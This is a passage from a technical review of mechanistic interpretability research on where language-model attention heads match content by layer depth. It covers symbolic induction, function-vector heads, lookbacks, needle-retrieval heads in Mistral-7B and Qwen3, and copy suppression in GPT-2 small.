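Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report the closest match to a three-stage account in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3-70B short puzzles with arbitrary words, in which the third item repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). Each prompt has two complete examples and the first two items of another, and the model gives the right third item 95% of the time.

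To find heads that carry the rule, they compared pairs of prompts with the same correct answer but different rules. The pair below has one example per prompt to keep it short.

| Prompt | Complete example | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA rule | cat, dog, cat | pen, cup | pen |
| ABB rule | dog, cat, cat | cup, pen | pen |

The team inserted a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries the literal answer, nothing should change, because the answer is "pen" in both. If it carries "repeat the second item", the first prompt should now produce "cup", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The score is the change in the logit difference between "cup" and "pen" ("cup" minus "pen"). To find heads that carry the literal answer, the team ran a second test that kept the rule the same and swapped the two items of the incomplete example.

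The tests identified three groups of heads.

| Heads | Layers | Attend from | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | the third item of each complete example | the earlier item that it repeats |
| Symbolic induction | intermediate | the end of the prompt | the third item of each complete example |
| Retrieval | later | the end of the prompt | the item that the model should output next |

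According to Yang's team, the symbol abstraction heads compare literal tokens and output a role, A or B, based on which items are the same. The symbolic induction heads use the roles in the examples to predict the next role. The retrieval heads then find the item with that role in the incomplete example and copy its token. They attend only a few tokens back, unlike the heads usually called retrieval heads.

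The model depends on all three groups of heads. When the team ablated heads from any one group, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When it started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, it had to ablate nearly all of them for a similar effect. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads grouped mostly by role but retained some information about the tokens, so the roles are only approximately abstract.

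The order resembles the three-part picture, but only the middle stage fits it without adjustment. The early heads match tokens instead of positions, as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small do. The later heads help prepare the output, but they also find their target by matching, apparently on the target's role.

A model can solve the same kind of puzzle without all three groups. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on puzzles with one complete example. Three heads in layer 1 became symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads appeared. Instead, the model kept the two items of the incomplete example in separate subspaces at the last position, and successive layers rotated these subspaces to bring the right item to the output. A linear probe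 could read the items' roles in layers 0 to 4 and the correct answer in layers 7 to 11.

Li and Webb then asked what makes a network represent the rule. They averaged the residual vectors at the third item separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. Adding the difference between the two averages to a new prompt should make the model follow the other rule, and the flip rate is the share of prompts for which it does.

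| What varied in the training data | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | 100% | about 0% | 0% | 98% |

The models trained on only 200 prompts did not solve new puzzles, but the models for which each token always had the same role did, apparently by learning each token's role. Models with small vocabularies also solved the puzzles at first without an abstract rule and developed one only after much more training. The diversity of the data mattered more than the architecture. A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. The flip test changes every layer at once, so it cannot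 show which layers compute the rule. Li and Webb suspect that the other two groups of heads need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

### Function-vector heads

Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of Llama-3-70B, the symbolic induction score hardly correlated with prefix matching on random tokens (0.13). It correlated strongly with the function-vector score (0.82), which suggests that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are largely the same. However, they measured both of these scores on the same ABA and ABB puzzles, so the correlation may be lower on other tasks.

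The function-vector score measures how well a head's output conveys a task. For antonyms, for example, one gives the model prompts with pairs such as "hot, cold" and averages the head's output at the end. One then shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer show the task, and replaces the head's output with the average from the intact prompts:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{shuffled examples, average output inserted}) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

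In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared this score with the induction score in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They labelled the top 2% of heads on each score as function-vector heads and induction heads, respectively. Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper on average.

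Seven models had no head with both labels, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and if the two scores were unrelated, fewer than one head on average would be in the top 2% for both. In GPT-2 small, the top 2% is only about three heads, so little can be concluded from the lack of overlap there. The scores are still related, since in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

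This relation can distort ablations, because removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

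When Olsson and colleagues earlier linked induction heads to in-context learning, they instead measured how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two findings are therefore compatible, since induction heads help the model predict long texts and function-vector heads help it apply a task from examples.

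Some function-vector heads start as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction scores rose after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector scores after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of lasting induction heads, then lost them as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possible explanation, that a head keeps both functions and divides its attention between them, does not easily account for why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage.

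Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English translation prompt and inserted them into a German-to-Russian one. Llama-2-7B then gave the same word in English instead of Russian, which indicates that these outputs contain information about the target language. Inserting the outputs of concept heads changes the word but not the language, so the two groups have different roles. However, in each of the two Llama models the team tested, a single head scores highest on both measures.

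### Addresses and pointers

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that match tokens by the order in which a text introduces people and objects. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, regardless of the word used.

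The model then uses what the team calls a lookback. It copies one piece of information to two places, as an address next to something that it may need later and as a pointer at the token that will need it. A head whose query contains the pointer attends to the key with the matching address and retrieves the information stored there, the payload. For the question about Carla, this happens twice:

1. At "coffee", the address consists of the marks for Carla and the cup, "second person" and "second container". The question supplies a pointer with the same marks. The payload is the drink's mark, "second drink".
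2. "Second drink" becomes the pointer for the next lookback. It matches the same mark at "coffee", and the payload is the word "coffee".

Ordinary induction compares the current token with copied information. In a lookback, both sides of the comparison can be information copied from elsewhere, so the two tokens don't need to resemble each other.

To show that the model uses these marks, the team ran a second story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They copied the residual vector at the last token of this prompt into the original prompt, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the vector already held the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", because the vector held "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts, so the model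 must have used the mark.

Similar exchanges at other tokens show where the model holds each piece of information. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers, which gives the following depths.

| Information | Tokens that hold it | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for person and container | the names and containers | 20 to 34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Address and mark for the drink | the drinks | 33 to 38 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
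| Pointer to the correct drink | last token of the prompt | 34 to 52 | 0.43 to 0.66 |
| The word for the drink | last token of the prompt | after 56 | above 0.71 |

The last lookback, which retrieves the word, thus happens between layers 52 and 56. When the story states that one person can see what the other does, the model uses another lookback between layers 24 and 31. This lookback connects the statement to the question and lets the model take into account what the observer has seen.

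The content these heads match is order of mention, which is itself a kind of position. The evidence comes from 80 pairs of templated stories with two people in each. It shows which layers hold the information more precisely than it shows which heads move it.

### Is deeper matching more abstract?

Part of this claim follows from the architecture. A head can match tokens by rhyme, role or order of mention only after lower layers have computed that property, unless the similarity is already in the embeddings, as with L1H11 in GPT-2 small. But the architecture doesn't require higher heads to match more abstractly, since they may still be able to match identical tokens.

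Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads are deeper and appear later in training than induction heads. From this they speculate that function-vector heads may perform more abstract computations. Because they infer the abstraction partly from depth, their result cannot also be used as evidence that abstraction increases with depth.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested the relation more directly, with prompts about everyday situations. In one prompt, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model has to say where the painting is now. For each prompt, they wrote three versions that change the relation, such as replacing "north of" with "south of", and three that change an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a vase. They inserted each head's output from a changed version into the original and measured the effect on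 the answer. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, heads that respond to the details tended to be in earlier layers than heads that respond to the relation.

However, changing the relation in these prompts also changes the correct answer, while changing the detail does not. A late head that only carries the word "north" or "south" to the output would therefore count as sensitive to the abstract relation, so the trend could reflect how close a head is to the answer. The test also measures the effect of a head's output, not what its queries and keys compare.

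The prompt pairs in Yang and colleagues' study avoid this problem because the correct answer is the same under both rules. They show abstract information in the early and intermediate layers of Llama-3-70B and literal answers in the later ones. The heads that supply those answers still seem to match on roles. Similarly, in the stories about Bob and Carla, the last match is on order of mention and retrieves a literal word. In both cases, the late heads still match on abstract information but copy literal words, so how abstract the model looks in its later layers depends on whether one measures what the heads match or what they copy.

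## Where are the heads that read far back in the text?

Heads that find something far back in a text and copy it towards the output are mostly in the middle layers or above. In Mistral-7B, the clearest ones are at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.71. Some scores place them closer to the output, but these scores measure what a head writes rather than how it finds its target. These heads are so rare in Mistral-7B that they hardly affect a layer's average attention.

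### The retrieval score

To test long-range reading, researchers plant a short statement, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and ask a question about it. Wenhao Wu and colleagues used this test in 2024 to define retrieval heads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the score in a compact form. Let $y_t$ be the answer token that the model generates at step $t$, and let $j^*$ be the position that gets the head's largest attention weight at that step. The head earns a point if this position is in the needle and holds the same token as the model is generating:

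$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j^* \text{ is in the needle and } x_{j^*} = y_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_{j^*}$ is the token at position $j^*$, and the retrieval score is the average of $r_t$ over the steps. Suppose the needle contains the code 7 3 9 and the model has just written the 7. A head earns a point if it attends most to the 3 in the needle. An induction head would attend to the same place, because the 3 follows an earlier 7. The score therefore does not separate retrieval heads from induction heads on literal copying. It also does not measure the head's output, so we have to assume that the head copies the token it attends to.

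### A census of Mistral-7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, by Mark Oskin (November 2026), covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B (32 layers of 32 heads). Oskin ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and recorded where each head attended from 102,400 positions. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, which here include the start marker, the first 64 positions and line breaks. The table breaks down the rest.

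| Target of the attention | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content tokens at least 65 back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens, such as commas and articles, at least 65 back | 17.3% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
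| The same, but matched on a middle layer's state instead of the token | 1.7% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| The token before that occurrence | 1.0% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

Just over half of this attention stays within 64 tokens. Classic induction, in the eighth row, takes less than 2%.

To find out which attention helps predict the next token, Oskin turned attention patterns into simple rules. One rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that a group of heads attends to and predicts the token that followed it. A rule is useful if it agrees with the model's top prediction where a fixed predictor that uses only the words does not.

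Oskin selected 16 "reader heads" for this rule on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. Both selections included the same 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22. The rule raised agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Always using the latest occurrence raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best method that used only the text raised it by just under 1 point. Rules based on attention to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9 to 16 back added at most 0.08 points.

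The band is wider, from layer 7 to layer 31, when the heads are chosen by searching all of them for the 40 whose attention predicts best. Of these 40, 37 were in layers 15 to 22 or 25 to 31, so heads usefully read earlier occurrences as late as the last layer.

The reader heads do more than match the longest repeated phrase. In about a tenth of the cases where the rule made a prediction, the heads were right and a search for the longest matching phrase was wrong. In roughly 80% of those cases, the occurrence they attended to had a different token before it. After "to pay the", for example, the heads attended to "to tell the" in the previous scene, where the next word was "coach". Phrase matching failed in all of these cases by definition, so they show that the heads can use other content but not how much they rely on it.

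### Induction and identity matching in the same layers

Oskin measured how strongly each head prefers repeated material with a quantity called lift. For keys that end or follow a match of $m$ tokens,

$$\text{lift}(m) = \frac{\text{average attention on keys with a match of length } m}{\text{the head's average attention at the same distance}}$$

A lift of 1 means no preference. Lift compares tokens at the same distance, so a head cannot get a high lift just by attending to nearby text.

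Suppose the text contains "the old coach" and later "the old", and the current token is the second "old". The induction alignment is with the earlier "coach", which follows the two-token match "the old". The duplicate alignment is with the earlier "old", which ends that match. The table shows five of the 13 reader heads.

| Head | Induction lift, 1 token | Induction lift, 2 tokens | Duplicate lift, 1 token | Duplicate lift, 2 tokens | Duplicate lift, 3 or more |
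|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L18H0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| L18H2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| L15H21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 100.0 | 124.3 |
| L20H23 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 11.1 | 47.4 | 64.1 |
| L17H27 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| All 1,024 heads, weighted by attention | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

L18H0 is close to a textbook induction head. It puts 51% of its attention on tokens that follow a match. When the match is one token long, it attends less to the earlier copy than to an average token. L15H21 does the reverse and puts 29% of its attention on earlier copies. By one-token lift, nine of the 13 heads favour the token after the match and four favour the earlier copy.

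Heads therefore match on token identity again in the middle of the stack, well above the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small. But in L15H21, the lift rises sixfold when the preceding token matches too. This corresponds to adding about 1.8 to the attention score, because softmax exponentiates scores. A head in the first layer cannot respond this way, because its keys contain nothing about neighbouring tokens. In the census, the only heads whose duplicate lift fell as the match grew longer were in layer 0.

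Almost all the matching heads above the first layer respond to match length. Of the 107 heads with an induction lift of at least 3 when one token matches, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high on longer matches. The keys seem to supply the information about length, since a far key holds traces of the tokens before it, weaker the further back they are. The token itself makes a contribution of size 4.9, and the four before it contribute 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. This decline may be why a third matching token adds much less to the lift than a second.

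Previous-token heads in the early layers probably write these traces. Oskin used the weights to identify a broader set of 248 heads that read such keys, and 167 of them had their strongest source in layer 0 or 1. Those source heads put 0.49 of their attention on the previous token, compared with 0.018 for heads in general. This is the K-composition of the induction circuit, with positional heads in the early layers and content matching in the middle layers.

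The four heads that attend to the earlier copy cannot copy the following token from there. In a transformer of this kind, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the position of the earlier "old" cannot reveal that "coach" came next. The heads might instead copy the prediction that the model had formed at that position, or produce input that a later head uses. Oskin's rule shows that their attention picks out a useful occurrence, but not that their output carries the prediction. Oskin did not ablate any of the reader heads, so the census cannot show what the model would lose without them.

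### What a match over a long distance needs

RoPE's slow pairs carry much of the match between a token and one far behind it. Mistral-7B has 64 pairs per head, numbered from 0, and pair $k$ turns by $10^{-6k/64}$ radians per token. If a pair gives a dependable match only while it has turned by less than about one radian, the number of usable pairs at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is

$$n(\Delta) = 64\left(1 - \frac{\ln \Delta}{\ln 10^6}\right)$$

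rounded down. This leaves 39 pairs at 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000 and 15 at 32,768, the longest text that Mistral-7B's training covers.

Those last 15 pairs are 23% of the total, but in a test on one long document they supplied 59% of the attention score for tokens between 1,000 and 8,000 back. When Oskin kept only these pairs in all keys older than 1,024 tokens, prediction loss rose by 0.03 and the model still found all 38 planted needles. With only the 15 fastest pairs, the model found none of 30 needles. This second result is harder to interpret because the change also removed nearly all attention from the sink, which alone could ruin the model's output.

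A further test changed the positions assigned to the keys but not their content. Mistral-7B found the needle in all 7,500 trials, even when every far key had the same position. Reading a far needle is thus almost purely symbolic in the sense of the swap test, and this evidence is cleaner than that from swapping whole sentences. However, accuracy fell to 21% when the needle was 100,000 tokens away, well outside the trained range. This is consistent with the proof by Barbero and colleagues that matching through slow pairs cannot stay reliable at arbitrary lengths.

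A far match needs a shared word. Oskin planted a seven-digit code next to a particular word, along with three similar decoys, and asked for the code. The question either used that word or described it without any of the same content words, such as "the pet" when the text mentions a cat. In the table, "far" means about 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models.

| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
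|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, far | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word, far | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The larger model can handle descriptions over longer distances than the others, but it fails as completely as they do at the longest distances. Rotation does not seem to be the cause. When Oskin gave the needle's keys a much closer position in Mistral-7B, the model answered 24 of 25 questions that used the exact word but only one of 25 that used a description. When the model first wrote down what the description referred to, its score rose from 9 to 56 out of 81, because the question then contained the exact word.

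Models can clearly match by meaning at short range, as concept induction also suggests. The test records only answers, so it cannot show which heads stop finding the needle as the distance grows. The reader heads do not show this either, because the rule that selected them considers only earlier occurrences of the current token and would have excluded a head that reads far back by meaning.

### The same mix at every depth

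Oskin found that the division of attention varied little between groups of layers. In every group, tokens within 64 positions received 48% to 57% of attention, distant content tokens 18% to 19%, and distant function tokens 13% to 22%. These shares should vary much more if early layers mainly attended to nearby tokens and middle layers mainly attended to tokens further back.

Individual heads are not specialised either, by this measure. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The median head put only 23% of its non-sink attention on its main target. Distant content was the main target for 490 heads, with some in every layer. These heads made up 145 of the 256 heads (57%) in layers 15 to 22, compared with 45% in the rest of the model.

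The average can be flat despite the specialised band because the band contains so few heads. The shares of attention that the 13 reader heads give to either kind of match add up to the attention of about 2.2 whole heads, less than 1% of the total for the 256 heads in those layers. If all of this matching disappeared, the average for the layers would barely change, even if the model could no longer copy from distant text.

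The categories also record where attention lands but not why. A first-layer head that averages over the surrounding text may give the same share of its attention to distant content as a middle-layer head that finds one name.

Other measurements from the same study do change with depth. Sinks take 84% of attention in layer 2 but only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. The table leaves out sinks, so it doesn't show this difference. When Oskin shifted the positions of far keys by up to 64 tokens, the heads whose scores changed were concentrated in layer 1, while 391 heads showed no real effect. Lad and colleagues had also found more attention to the five preceding tokens in the early layers of other models. Their window is much narrower than 64 tokens, so both results may be right.

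For Mistral-7B on novels, the census rules out a strong form of the three-part picture, in which content matching fills the middle layers. Induction might have a larger share in text with more exact repetition, such as code, and the census covers only one model.

### Retrieval heads in two Qwen3 models

The retrieval heads of two larger models sit higher. *Full Attention Strikes Back* scores the heads of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think, two Alibaba models with 48 layers and 1,536 heads each. The researchers put the same needle at the beginning and the end of a long document. They then measured how much attention flows from the second copy, $N_2$, to the first, $N_1$:

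$$R(h) = \frac{1}{|N_2|}\sum_{i \in N_2}\sum_{j \in N_1} a_{ij}$$

Almost all the high scores are in the second half of both models' layers. The paper suggests that early layers are still building the meaning of each token, which would make matches over long distances unreliable, but it does not test this.

Unlike the score by Wu and colleagues, this one counts all attention to the first needle, whether it falls on the same token, the token after it or any other. A duplicate-token head in the first layer could therefore get a high score, but such a head divides its attention among all copies of a token, and the needle's common words occur throughout a long document. The score would thus understate identity matching in the lowest layers unless the needle consists of rare words.

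The late pattern has at least one exception, since the paper lists L2H19, at a relative depth of 0.04, as a retrieval head. Retrieval heads also differ widely in focus. In a text of about 64,000 tokens, 90% of L43H31's attention fell on just 21 tokens, while the same share was spread over 10,468 tokens for L2H19 and 24,621 for L24H25. Those last two heads still score high enough to be labeled retrieval heads.

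The researchers also built a faster version of the model in which all but the top-scoring heads could read only the last 8,192 tokens and a few sink tokens. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics questions was 88.2% when either 15% or 30% of heads could read further back, but 79.3% when only 10% could. The model had some extra training after the change, so this is not a clean ablation, but it suggests that long-range reading depends on a limited group of heads.

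### Scoring heads by what they write

All the scores so far depend on attention alone, so they can miss a head that attends to one word and raises the logit of another. In an example from Gema and colleagues, the needle connects a person named Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the correct answer is "Yuki". A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" would get no credit under Wu's score, but it may still raise the logit of "Yuki", presumably because an earlier layer has already moved information about Yuki to that position.

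Their method, logit-contribution scoring, instead measures how much each attended position adds to the logit of the correct answer $y$:

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_y$$

The vector $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that the model reads as evidence for $y$. The head's score is the total contribution from the needle minus the contribution of an average stretch of the same length elsewhere. With a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$,

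$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

In the paper's example, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Twelve average tokens outside the needle would contribute 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer regardless of which tokens they attend to.

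Gema and colleagues applied the score to NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few or no words. Qwen3-8B's answers had an average overlap of 0.401 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest logit contributions reduced this to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 by Wu's score, computed on ordinary needles, reduced it to 0.292. Knowledge that does not come from the prompt, such as which country a city is in, stayed largely intact.

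The team replaced each head's query with an average query and left its keys, values and output weights unchanged. The head could still write to the residual stream, but it could no longer direct its attention according to the current token. The collapse therefore shows that the model depends on these heads selecting their targets by content.

Removing any head that writes the answer might lower the answer's logit, whether or not the head retrieves anything. To test this, the team ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the answer come mainly from outside the needle. The model's accuracy barely changed.

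### How close to the output?

Logit contributions favour late layers more strongly than Wu's score does. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, most of the top heads by either measure are in late layers, but those by Wu's score also include heads in the early and middle layers. The table shows where the ten highest logit contributions occur in each model. Each contribution is for a group of heads that share keys and values to save memory.

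| Model | Layers in the model | Layers of the top ten groups | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29 to 34 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30 to 38 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54 to 62 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41 to 53 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | 27 to 57 | 0.43 to 0.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0 to 47 | 0 to 1 |

The pattern is very similar across the three Qwen3 models but not across the two Gemma models, so a model's family does not determine it.

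The score could favour late layers for a reason unrelated to retrieval. It compares a head's output directly with the final answer direction, ignoring any layers in between. This matters little for a head near the top, because few layers follow it. But the many layers after an early head can turn its output into evidence for the answer, and the score doesn't measure that change.

Gema and colleagues checked for this bias in two ways. The first used a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that translates its residual vectors into the model's final predictions. In Gemma-3-27B, the high scores stayed in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 also scored high. The tuned lens corrects only part of the bias, because a linear map cannot capture everything that feed-forward networks do to a head's output.

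The second check measured each head's effect on the answer. The team ran the model once with the needle and once with the needle missing or scrambled, then inserted one head's activity from the first run into the second. In Qwen3-8B, the ten heads that did most to restore the answer were in layers 22 to 35, mostly in the last three layers. In Gemma-3-12B they were in layers 35 to 45. The heads therefore still tend to be in the upper layers without the direct comparison, but they are mostly different heads. Only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B appear on both lists, and the layer-0 heads of Gemma-3-12B are missing from the second.

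The advantage of logit contributions over attention scores also varies between models. The team computed the same contrast between needle and surroundings from attention weights alone. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads by this simpler score left an overlap of 0.148, compared with 0.000 for the top 50 by logit contribution. In Gemma-3-27B, the simpler score was better at finding important heads. Ablating its top 20 reduced the overlap to 0.118, while ablating the top 20 by logit contribution left it at 0.369.

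Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found in *HydraHead* that where these heads appear depends on the measure. Measured by logit contributions, the heads that matter for retrieval are concentrated in the deeper layers. For Qwen3-1.7B, they then replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing a different answer, and traced which earlier heads fed into the important ones. By this test, only 29 of 448 heads were critical, and they were scattered across the layers. Removing the top few made needle retrieval collapse. Counting the earlier heads may partly explain the wider spread, since a head can be essential without writing the answer itself.

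*RCSTAT* (Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads without using the correct answer, and the highest-ranking heads in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were in the middle layers. It compares attention scores before the softmax, and a head ranks high if the generated text matches the prompt more strongly than it matches itself. These heads were useful for tracing an answer to its source. On one dataset, the top 20 heads of the 8B model identified the right passage 93.9% of the time, compared with 90.5% for all heads together and 29.5% for the bottom 20. But the ranking averages over all pairs of prompt and generated tokens, so it favours heads that respond to much of the prompt. A head that responds only to one relevant detail would rank low, even if the answer depends on that head.

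## Do the heads in the last layers format the output, or still match content?

The best-understood heads near the top of a model still match content, attending to tokens based on their identity or on what lower layers have computed about them. Researchers have also found heads that put an answer in the required form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the target language of a translation. But few studies have looked for these formatting heads, and several of those found are near the middle of the model.

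### Name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John circuit backwards from the output. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach the prediction without passing through any later head. The three heads that contributed most to the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" were the name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0.

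At the last word of the sentence, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average. The more attention they put on a name, the more they raise its logit (correlation above 0.81). To test whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

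Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the token "John" and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. The name movers therefore match content in attending to names, but which name they attend to depends mostly on a position supplied by content-matching heads in earlier layers. When an added sentence repeated "Mary" as well, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%.

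Indirect object identification does not need late layers. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, a model with one layer and two heads solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly, although it had only six names and two fixed word orders to learn.

### A head that matches the model's own prediction

Wang's team found two more late heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to names but lower their logits. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what L10H7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends from "and" to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

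L10H7's query contains the token the model is about to predict, and it matches the key at an earlier occurrence of that token, whereas duplicate-token and induction heads match on the current token.

The team tested this on the head's weights. Let $u_t$ be the direction that the model reads as evidence for token $t$ at the output, and $m_s$ the vector that the first feed-forward network produces for token $s$. With $M$ as the head's combined query and key matrix, the score between a prediction of $t$ and an earlier token $s$ is

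$$s(t, s) = u_t\, M\, m_s^\top$$

For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the key that best matched a prediction of the token was the token itself.

This result alone would not rule out plain same-token matching, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to read output predictions. The team therefore repeated the test with $m_t$ in place of $u_t$, so that the query contained $t$ as the current token rather than as a prediction. A duplicate-token head should rank the matching token high in this version, but L10H7 ranked it much lower.

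The weights also show that for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten it suppresses most.

To find out how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, McDougall's team removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They then compared the predictions with those of the intact model:

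$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original ones. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2% of its direct effect, so nearly all of that effect comes from tokens that the model was already predicting.

In another test, removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by only 5%, because later heads compensated. McDougall's team attributes 39% of this compensation to L10H7 and L11H10, which suppress "Mary" less when the name movers no longer predict it. The direction $u_t$ explains only part of this response, which also depends on other information in the queries.

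L10H7 is at a relative depth of 0.91, so content matching in GPT-2 small continues almost to the output. The same weight test identified two heads in GPT-2 medium. Both are among the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name in that model. The evidence for copy suppression is weaker in the Pythia models.

The mechanism also affects how to interpret induction scores. On repeated random tokens, lower heads predict the next token B, and L10H7 then attends to the earlier B, as an induction head would. L10H7 finds the earlier B by matching it to the prediction, so it doesn't need information from a previous-token head. Some of the high induction scores in the upper layers of GPT-2 small may therefore come from heads that respond to induction by lower heads rather than perform it.

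### Turning an answer into a letter

A multiple-choice question is closer to a formatting task, because the model has to convert its chosen answer into a letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this step in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, using questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. The model scored 68% when it had to give the letter and 65% when the team scored the text of the answers instead. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% with letters, about the level of guessing, and 32% with answer text.

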